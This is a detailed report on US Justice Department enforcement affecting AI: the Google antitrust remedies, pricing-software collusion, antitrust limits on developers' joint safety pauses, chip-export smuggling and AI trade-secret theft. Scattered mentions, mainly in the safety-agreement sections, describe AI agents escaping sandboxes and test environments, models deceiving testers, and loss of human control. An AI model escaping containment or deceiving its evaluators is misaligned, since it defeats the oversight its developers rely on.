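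Google and the Justice Department have both appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment or, if that fails, to keep the shared data from AI companies such as OpenAI. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports Google's argument that these companies' products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported the department's appeal in February. The department has since stopped asking for the sale of Chrome and now seeks only a ban on Google's payments for search placement.

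Both sides of the payment dispute rely on the rise of AI. Mehta thought the payments had become more tolerable because AI companies have the money to compete with Google for default placement. He also feared that a ban would hurt the companies that receive the payments, and said he could reconsider if competition did not recover. The department replies that AI gives the market a rare chance to change, and that Google could use its monopoly profits to prevent that change while the court waits. The department's argument is stronger on timing, because a ban that arrives in several years may come too late to help, and Mehta himself accepted that Google's partners would have a reason to stay with it because it can pay more.

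In October 2026 the department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. More than six years after the department sued, the appeal is pending and the two sides are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the existing order. Google says the department's proposals go beyond what Mehta intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

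### Why courts rarely break companies up

A second case against Google ended in much the same way. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that the company illegally monopolized parts of the technology for selling online advertisements. In September 2026 she declined to make it sell any of that business and instead ordered changes in its conduct, including closer integration between its products and those of its rivals. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies in both cases fall well short of what the offenses warranted. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government.

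The Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the FTC lost in November 2025 and has appealed. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

These results make it unlikely that a court would break up a leading AI developer in the near future. The department would also have trouble proving a monopoly while several developers release competing models every few months. It has a better chance against companies that control something developers need, such as chips, cloud computing or access to users.

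### Pricing software and collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits. Under the per se rule, they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing between competitors, without that weighing. The department reserves criminal charges for agreements that fall under the per se rule.

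Pricing software complicates antitrust enforcement because it can coordinate competitors' prices without the competitors ever talking to each other. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department filed a civil suit against it in August 2024, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to push up rents for all of them. In December 2024, RealPage said the department had closed a separate criminal investigation.

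The Justice Department settled its case against RealPage in November 2025. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, though RealPage can still train its AI models on such data once it is at least 12 months old. RealPage cannot report rental prices for any area smaller than a state. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and must cooperate in the department's case against the remaining landlords. The states that had joined the suit did not sign the settlement. Wilson Sonsini suggests that the terms may reflect the Trump administration's wish to encourage the use of AI. California and New York had already passed laws limiting software that relies on competitors' pooled data.

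In May 2026 Daniel Glad, the head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained in *Old Crime, New Code* when competitors' use of the same pricing software becomes a crime. He compares the arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with each customer as the spokes. The customers commit a crime only if there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, because without one they have each just bought the same product.

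An agreement among the competitors who use the software can be hard to prove, and judges in private lawsuits have disagreed about what is enough. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let a case against Yardi, another maker of rental software, proceed on the theory that the per se rule applied. Judges dismissed two hotel pricing software cases, involving Cendyn and Caesars, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

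Glad thinks competitors can form such an agreement without meeting, if they take part understanding that the software will use their confidential data to set each other's prices. He extends the argument to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. If two competitors put confidential prices into the same model, knowing that it learns from what users type and will advise the other, the model could become the hub. He says most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. That is truer of consumer chatbots than of business services, whose providers commonly promise not to train on customers' data, so the scenario may be rarer than he implies. He also said he was not previewing a theory for charging anyone.

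Glad's position on intent is close to the ordinary criminal law of AI agents. Intent depends on what a person knew when deciding to contribute to the system and rely on it, and "the model did it" is not a defense. But prosecutors have an easier task here than under the computer fraud statute, because they must show that the defendant meant to join the agreement, not that the defendant knew it was illegal. A lawyer's approval therefore does not help the defendant. An individual can go to prison for up to ten years.

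As with other crimes customers commit using a model, the developer is guilty only if someone at the company knowingly took part. That is much easier to prove against a company that sells competitors a pricing tool built around their shared data than against one that sells a general chatbot.

Glad expects software to make cartels easier to catch, because it records each bid, prompt and change of settings. Engineers and sales staff may also know how the tool works, and any of them could report the cartel. In January 2026 the division paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online auctions of used cars. The first company to report a cartel can still avoid conviction under a separate leniency program, but its own employees may now report the cartel before it does.

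Competitors can also break the law by sharing information without agreeing on prices. The department has taken this view in civil cases and argues that sharing even averaged or outdated figures can do harm, according to Arnold & Porter. If courts agree, the department could challenge many more pricing tools, but only under the rule of reason and without criminal charges.

### What antitrust can do for safety

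In a merger review, the department can demand a great deal of information about an AI developer, including internal documents that compare its models with those of its rivals. It could learn about safety problems this way. But merger filings are confidential by law, with exceptions for court proceedings and Congress, so the department could not freely publish what it found. It also could not require the companies to pass a safety test as a condition of approval, unless the test would remedy a harm to competition.

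Safety can matter in a merger case as part of a product's quality. Suppose two developers compete for hospitals' business by offering models that make fewer dangerous mistakes. The department could argue that a merger would give them less reason to make their models safer, but would need customer surveys or sales records to prove it. If the hospitals chose mainly on price, the argument would fail, even if both models were unsafe.

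It is also unclear whether more competition would make AI safer. If there are several good alternatives, customers can leave a careless developer more easily, and no single company has as much control over an important technology. But a developer with close rivals also has more reason to cut testing short to release a model first. Developers could try to reduce that pressure by agreeing on common precautions, but this raises antitrust questions.

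Antitrust law concerns only competition, so judges and prosecutors do not have to settle any of this. Under the Google remedy, for example, an AI company that wants Google's data must show that it can protect the data and that it plans to compete, but not that its model is safe.

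## Antitrust law and safety agreements between AI developers

Some AI developers would rather slow down together, or at least agree on the same precautions, than act alone and risk losing customers to a less careful rival. But an agreement between competitors can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The department can sue over such an agreement and sometimes prosecute, so it influences how far developers may cooperate on safety.

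Fear of an antitrust case can limit how AI developers cooperate on safety, even if nobody brings one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that antitrust worries may explain why they did not test unreleased models.

### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if companies make an agreement. A developer that independently decides to stop training has not made one, even if its rivals soon do the same. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances such as private meetings, but the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior alone is not enough.

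The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Courts treat price fixing as unreasonable without weighing its effects, and this per se rule also covers agreements between competitors to divide up customers or limit output. The department only has to prove that the competitors made such an agreement. The companies cannot defend themselves by showing they did little harm or had good motives.

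A case under the rule of reason usually has three steps. The department must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a defined market. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for example by letting them build a product that none could build alone. If they do, the department can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. When the harm is obvious, judges sometimes take a "quick look" and skip the detailed study of the market.

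Customers can also sue for three times their losses, and each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. A developer that satisfies the department may therefore still face an expensive private case.

### Safety as a defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the department challenged a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. Under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public, so any exception for safety has to come from Congress.

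AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They would have a stronger defense if they showed that the agreement gave customers something useful, such as comparable test results.

Companies can also misuse a safety standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire safety association was deciding whether to approve plastic conduit (tubing for electrical wires) in a code that many governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if the groups that set them use objective expert judgment and stop companies with a stake in the result from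 biasing it.

The department has also challenged companies for slowing down together. In 1969 it sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### Three possible agreements

Suppose three developers sell most of the advanced AI models in the United States, and they agree to share incident reports. When an agent escapes a test environment or a user defeats a safeguard, the developer tells the other two how it happened and how to fix it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this agreement, because companies can exchange information without fixing prices or output.

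The antitrust risk would depend mostly on what the reports contain. A description of a software flaw is useful for safety and reveals little about business plans. A note that the flaw has delayed the next model until March is much riskier, because rivals would learn that they can delay their own models without losing ground. The developers could send the reports through an independent administrator who removes such details. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) recommends this kind of safeguard. Abbott was general counsel of the FTC from 2018 to 2021.

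With those precautions the risk is low. In a 2014 policy statement, the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, points out that the statement focuses on technical details such as IP addresses and doesn't adequately cover ways of tricking an AI model or corrupting its training data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts some sharing about cyber threats from antitrust law. A stopgap keeps the Act's protections in place only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Developers could plausibly use the exemption to share information about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but less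 easily about a model that deceives its testers.

An agreement to use a common test before release would probably fall under the rule of reason as well, but the antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do with a model that does badly. The risk is fairly low if they only agree to run the same tests for hacking and biological weapons and publish the results, because customers can compare models and each company still decides alone whether to release its own. An agreement not to release any model that fails would limit output, so the risk is moderate. The developers would want evidence that outside experts chose the passing score and that customers could not have judged the danger for themselves.

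The antitrust risk becomes high if the developers use the test to keep others out. Suppose the test costs $5 million to run, and they persuade cloud companies to refuse any model that has not passed it. A start-up with a good model and little money could then lose access to customers. A judge would want to know whether a cheaper test would have worked, and whether anyone had written that the test would hold back smaller rivals. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a burner maker sue after a trade association denied it a seal of approval and gas companies refused to supply fuel for its product.

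Suppose that, after a serious escape, the three developers agree to stop training their largest models for six weeks. The antitrust risk is high. Felstead notes that a court could easily treat a joint pause as a restriction of output, a classic violation of section 1. The department could ask for the per se rule on that basis. The developers would answer that judges reserve the rule for arrangements they know from experience to be almost always harmful, and that judges have no such experience with pauses in AI training.

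The developers would have a fair chance of winning that argument, but under *Professional Engineers* they still could not justify the halt by saying that slower training is safer. They would need to show a benefit to competition, for example that the halt let them repair software they all use. A specific danger and a fixed end date would help their case, while messages about saving on computing costs or protecting their lead would hurt it. Criminal charges seem unlikely if they announce the halt, since prosecutors mostly pursue secret cartels.

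Private damages could still be large. Suppose the developers have 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a jury finds that the halt made six weeks of service worth 5% less. Subscribers pay about $280 million in that time, so they would have lost about $14 million and could recover about $42 million, because antitrust law triples private damages.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a separate essay, which Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers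 did so "in a verifiable manner".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

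Altman and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Altman is right about incident reports and shared tests, which developers can probably arrange now if they are careful. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. But Amodei has good reason to want legal protection before discussing a joint slowdown.

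On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court, seeking to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down. That day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

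The suit looks weak on the public evidence. The executives endorsed an idea, but Huamani's report mentions no common schedule or end date, and a judge could dismiss the case under *Twombly*. The subscribers would have a much better case if private messages showed that the talks Lehane described led one company to promise a delay in return for a rival's delay. They would still have to rule out other reasons for slowing down. For example, OpenAI paused training later in September after its agents escaped a sandbox again, Fortune reported.

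As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the subscribers' claims. The department is not a party, but it can file a statement on how it interprets the law, as it has done in private suits over pricing software.

The subscribers do not object to developers asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Such an objection would be hard to sustain, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), even when companies lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. The three hypothetical developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a law requiring a six-week halt, although they could not safely agree among themselves to halt.

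### Ways to lower the risk

Developers that want to cooperate have several ways to reduce the risk, but most of them offer little help with a joint halt:

| Route | Protection from customers' suits | Could it cover a joint halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Yes, but the department could change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Single instead of triple damages | Almost certainly not |
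| Defense Production Act agreement | A full defense | Possibly, with the Attorney General's approval |
| New collaboration guidelines | None | Unlikely |
| Exemption by Congress | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

In a business review letter, the Antitrust Division states whether it currently intends to challenge something a company plans to do. The division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021 and then stopped. Dina Kallay, one of its senior officials, announced on 8 July 2026 that it would start again, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*. To request a letter, a developer must describe its plan and the market in detail, hand over all relevant data, and answer any further questions. The division can then approve, object or decline to give a view.

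The division has approved similar plans. In 2000 it cleared a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats, and in 2014 it cleared a commercial platform for the same purpose. A plan to share AI incident reports would have a good chance of approval if the reports left out prices and release dates.

The Antitrust Division used to take three to six months to answer requests for business review letters, and Morrison Foerster expects replies could take longer now because the division is short of staff. That is far too slow for a six-week halt after an emergency. Developers could ask in advance about a plan for future emergencies, or the division could speed up, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it promised answers on public health projects within seven days. A favorable letter would not bind judges or private plaintiffs,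 and new leaders at the division could reverse it. As of early December 2026, the division does not appear to have published a letter on AI safety.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. The companies must notify the department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and the government then publishes a notice naming the members and describing the project's purpose. Courts must judge the project under the rule of reason, and customers who sue and win can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. The law would suit a joint laboratory for testing models. But Felstead notes that it excludes agreements restricting output, so damages in the subscription example would remain $42 million instead of falling to $14 million. He suggests that Congress add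 a narrow exception for pauses tied to a particular danger, with a time limit.

Congress extended the same law to standards organizations in 2004. The extension protects the organizations but not the companies that take part in them, so developers that wrote a common test through one could still face triple damages.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection now available. Much of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 has no expiry date. It lets the President, or an official acting for the President, bring competitors together when conditions may directly threaten national defense. Officials run the meetings and keep a transcript. An agreement takes effect only if the sponsoring official certifies that it is necessary and the Attorney General finds in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the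 agreement then have a defense against antitrust cases brought by the government or private plaintiffs.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so a deal to stop training AI models would be an unusual use of the law. The government could argue that a model able to attack power grids threatens national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. But the government would first have to want a slowdown, and President Trump has rejected calls to limit the technology.

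New guidelines would be less powerful but easier to adopt. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines they had used since 2000 to explain how they judged collaboration between competitors. The agencies advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead, as the American Action Forum notes. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what a replacement should cover. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the withdrawal had left companies without guidance in an important area.

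Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the largest developers, because the general safe zone covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Abbott, who thinks market shares are a poor guide in fast-changing industries, would protect work on AI safety tests and standards based on its purpose. He would not protect bare agreements on output, so a joint halt might not be protected. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December 2026.

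### An exemption from Congress

Congress could protect developers from both the department and private plaintiffs with an antitrust exemption. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio drafted one in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would explicitly allow developers to coordinate a pause in training or release to reduce certain serious risks, including attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over a model. They would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing of the danger and the planned restriction, but would not need approval.

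Latta's exemption would give developers less certainty than they might expect. A developer facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. It would also lose its protection if either agency found that it was acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

The notices would be secret, and the agencies could use them only when deciding whether to seek an injunction against the cooperation. The department might therefore learn from a notice that several developers thought a model was dangerous, but be unable to use that notice in any other investigation.

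Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill in July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defense against Chinese theft of American models. The summary also mentions loss of control over AI systems, but not joint delays. Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund support the bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

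*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted any AI exemption by early December.

The administration has been more open to cooperation against China than to a joint slowdown. In April, the White House promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. That month, Assefi said he was open to "creative solutions" but still had to stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By October, the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", or building a barrier that protects leading companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'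 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The objection has support outside the administration. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The objection is strongest against a joint halt. The leading developers could all save money with less fear that a rival would overtake them. Companies outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, unless regulation held them back too. This may be why Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The objection is much weaker against incident reports, which could help small developers as much as large ones if the reporting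 system is open to everyone.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, though it does not name the experts or give a count. Two of those quoted suggested business review letters. One asked for prompt replies and also warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another expert, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to asking the agencies to weigh safety against competition because they lack the authority and expertise.

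One of the experts who opposed an exemption wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. Regulation would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, since developers do not need to agree with one another to follow a binding federal rule.

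## National security enforcement

The department already administers one binding rule that affects AI developers. The rule took effect in April 2025 and restricts deals that would give China and certain other countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The department also uses other national security laws to keep American technology and data away from foreign rivals, but Congress or another agency sets the detailed terms of those laws.

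| Tool | Who sets the detailed rules | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term per offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A willful violation | 20 years |
| Economic espionage | Congress, in the statute | Theft of a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Trade secret theft | Congress, in the statute | Theft for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that it would harm the owner | 10 years |
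| Bulk data rule | Justice Department | A willful violation | 20 years |
| Foreign investment review | Treasury Department | Nothing, because enforcement is mainly civil | None |

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technology need an export license, and for which countries. Its control list includes Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips and servers containing them, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Developers use these chips to train and run AI models.

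The Commerce Department can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if nobody there knew about the violation. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 it must prove that the violation was willful. This generally means the defendant knew the export was illegal, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors often add a smuggling charge, which carries up to ten years in prison.

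The two departments also investigate together. The Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* describes a joint team that includes the FBI, Homeland Security agents and 14 US attorneys' offices. The Biden administration later put AI at the top of the team's priorities, according to the Department of Justice.

One investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to guilty pleas in October 2025 from Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global. Over about seven months, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers and hid the real recipients. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and Hsu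 faced up to ten years in prison (FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*).

Court documents described by The Wire China detail one order. In January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips, or roughly $23,000 per chip. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split it into three transactions.

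Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, with conspiring to break export laws, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods (Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025)).

On 8 December 2025, the day the department announced the operation, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Prosecutors do not control such decisions, and although unlicensed exports remained illegal, this one weakened the argument that China must never have these chips.

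A larger case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. The March 2026 indictment accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and two associates of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. Fox News reported that servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. According to prosecutors, the men hid the real customers behind a company in Southeast Asia and set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export laws and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, and the company told Singh, Freifeld and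 Nellis that it had cooperated.

The department has charged companies in other export cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties for selling design tools to a Chinese military university under another name. Prosecutors had strong evidence that employees knew who the customer was, including an email in which a sales manager in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters.

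Sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). A short sentence may not deter much when a single order can be worth tens of millions of dollars. Licensing can stop some shipments earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department has said it will require licenses for advanced chip exports to five more countries, with an exception based on US headquarters.

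Export law could cover AI models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed models. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Prosecutors cannot revive such a requirement, because criminal charges require a willful violation of an existing rule.

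### The dispute over Nvidia

In November 2026 public attention moved from the smugglers to Nvidia itself. One of its customers was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities suspect of diverting technology to China. On 17 November the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce published a timeline of the case:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
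- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The two departments said they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They did not accuse Nvidia of anything.

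The case drew more attention because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly had an affair with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese spy. According to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), he told House investigators that he had not believed she was a spy. He also said that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

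Fifteen national security and AI policy experts asked the department to investigate what Nvidia knew about the smuggling of its chips to China. In a letter quoted in *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), they asked whether Nvidia kept selling after it had evidence of diversion or "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. The AI advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter, and the signatories included a former CIA inspector general.

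Whether Nvidia knew of any export violation is a question of willful blindness, which export law covers more broadly than the computer fraud statute does. Commerce's rules forbid a company from selling controlled goods when it knows that an export violation is about to happen, and they define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone at Nvidia acted willfully. The published timeline helps Nvidia for the period after May 2025, because the company cut off Megaspeed within about a month of Commerce's request. Evidence of what its sales staff knew before then would matter more. An internal warning that managers ignored, or an email like the one at Cadence, could change the case considerably.

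ABC News reported on 2 December that Justice Department prosecutors had served Nvidia with subpoenas in recent weeks, as a witness and not as a subject of the investigation. A witness can still become a suspect because of the documents it hands over.

On 6 December Attorney General Blanche defended Nvidia in several television interviews. He called it a "good corporate citizen" that had an export compliance program and provided information when the government needed it. He said buyers had deceived Nvidia with false paperwork and staged photographs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Blanche says Nvidia, Huang, broke no laws*. But he was more careful than President Trump, who had said that the department had "exonerated" Huang. Blanche said prosecutors currently had no evidence that anyone at Nvidia had committed a crime but would bring charges if they found it, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump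 claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*.

He told CBS that the investigations were not into Nvidia, but told ABC the same day that there were "investigations going into his company" because of the other businesses it deals with. He most likely meant that prosecutors are examining Nvidia's sales without treating the company as a suspect.

Critics had already attacked an earlier version of this defense. Andrew Weissmann, a former head of the department's Fraud Section, wrote on 4 December that no known investigation of Nvidia could justify Blanche's confidence. He added that Nvidia had never had a chief compliance officer or a chief security officer and was only now trying to fill the posts. In his view, the department was ignoring its new guidance on corporate AI compliance, published the day before, because Huang was a friend of the President.

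Weissmann overstates his point about the guidance, which is meant for companies suspected of a crime, and Blanche says prosecutors do not yet suspect Nvidia. Weissmann's point about the compliance program is stronger, because having one does not show that it works. Nvidia had also not finished its own inquiry, which had delayed its quarterly financial filing. By vouching for Nvidia at that stage, Blanche made it harder for prosecutors to treat the company as a suspect later and gave people who already doubted the department's independence more reason to do so.

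### Theft of trade secrets

Export controls cover technology that a company sells, but when someone steals a developer's technology, prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which needs no agency rules. The Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights, training methods and chip designs can qualify.

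The Economic Espionage Act covers ordinary commercial theft as well as espionage. Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets when an employee takes files to help a competitor. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government.

That difference decided much of the case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI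 supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The main evidence of a link to the Chinese state was Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach international standards in computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

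Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier read the espionage statute fairly broadly, so that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government had sponsored the theft or that Ding had passed the secrets on (Courthouse News). But on 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. At most, the judge wrote, Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

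The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count had carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing. The State Department later sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), which did not require a jury verdict.

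The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. The espionage statute depends on that distinction even when the state promotes the same industry, which may frustrate prosecutors. The charge would be much easier to prove if the defendant had received payments from officials or sent them messages.

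The developer is usually the victim in these cases, but it can become a defendant if it hires a rival's engineer and knowingly uses files the engineer stole. The Act gives developers a reason to protect their secrets, because information that a company left open to everyone may not count as a trade secret. But the law imposes no security standard in advance, and a developer with weak security commits no offense when a thief takes its weights.

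### The department's rule on bulk data

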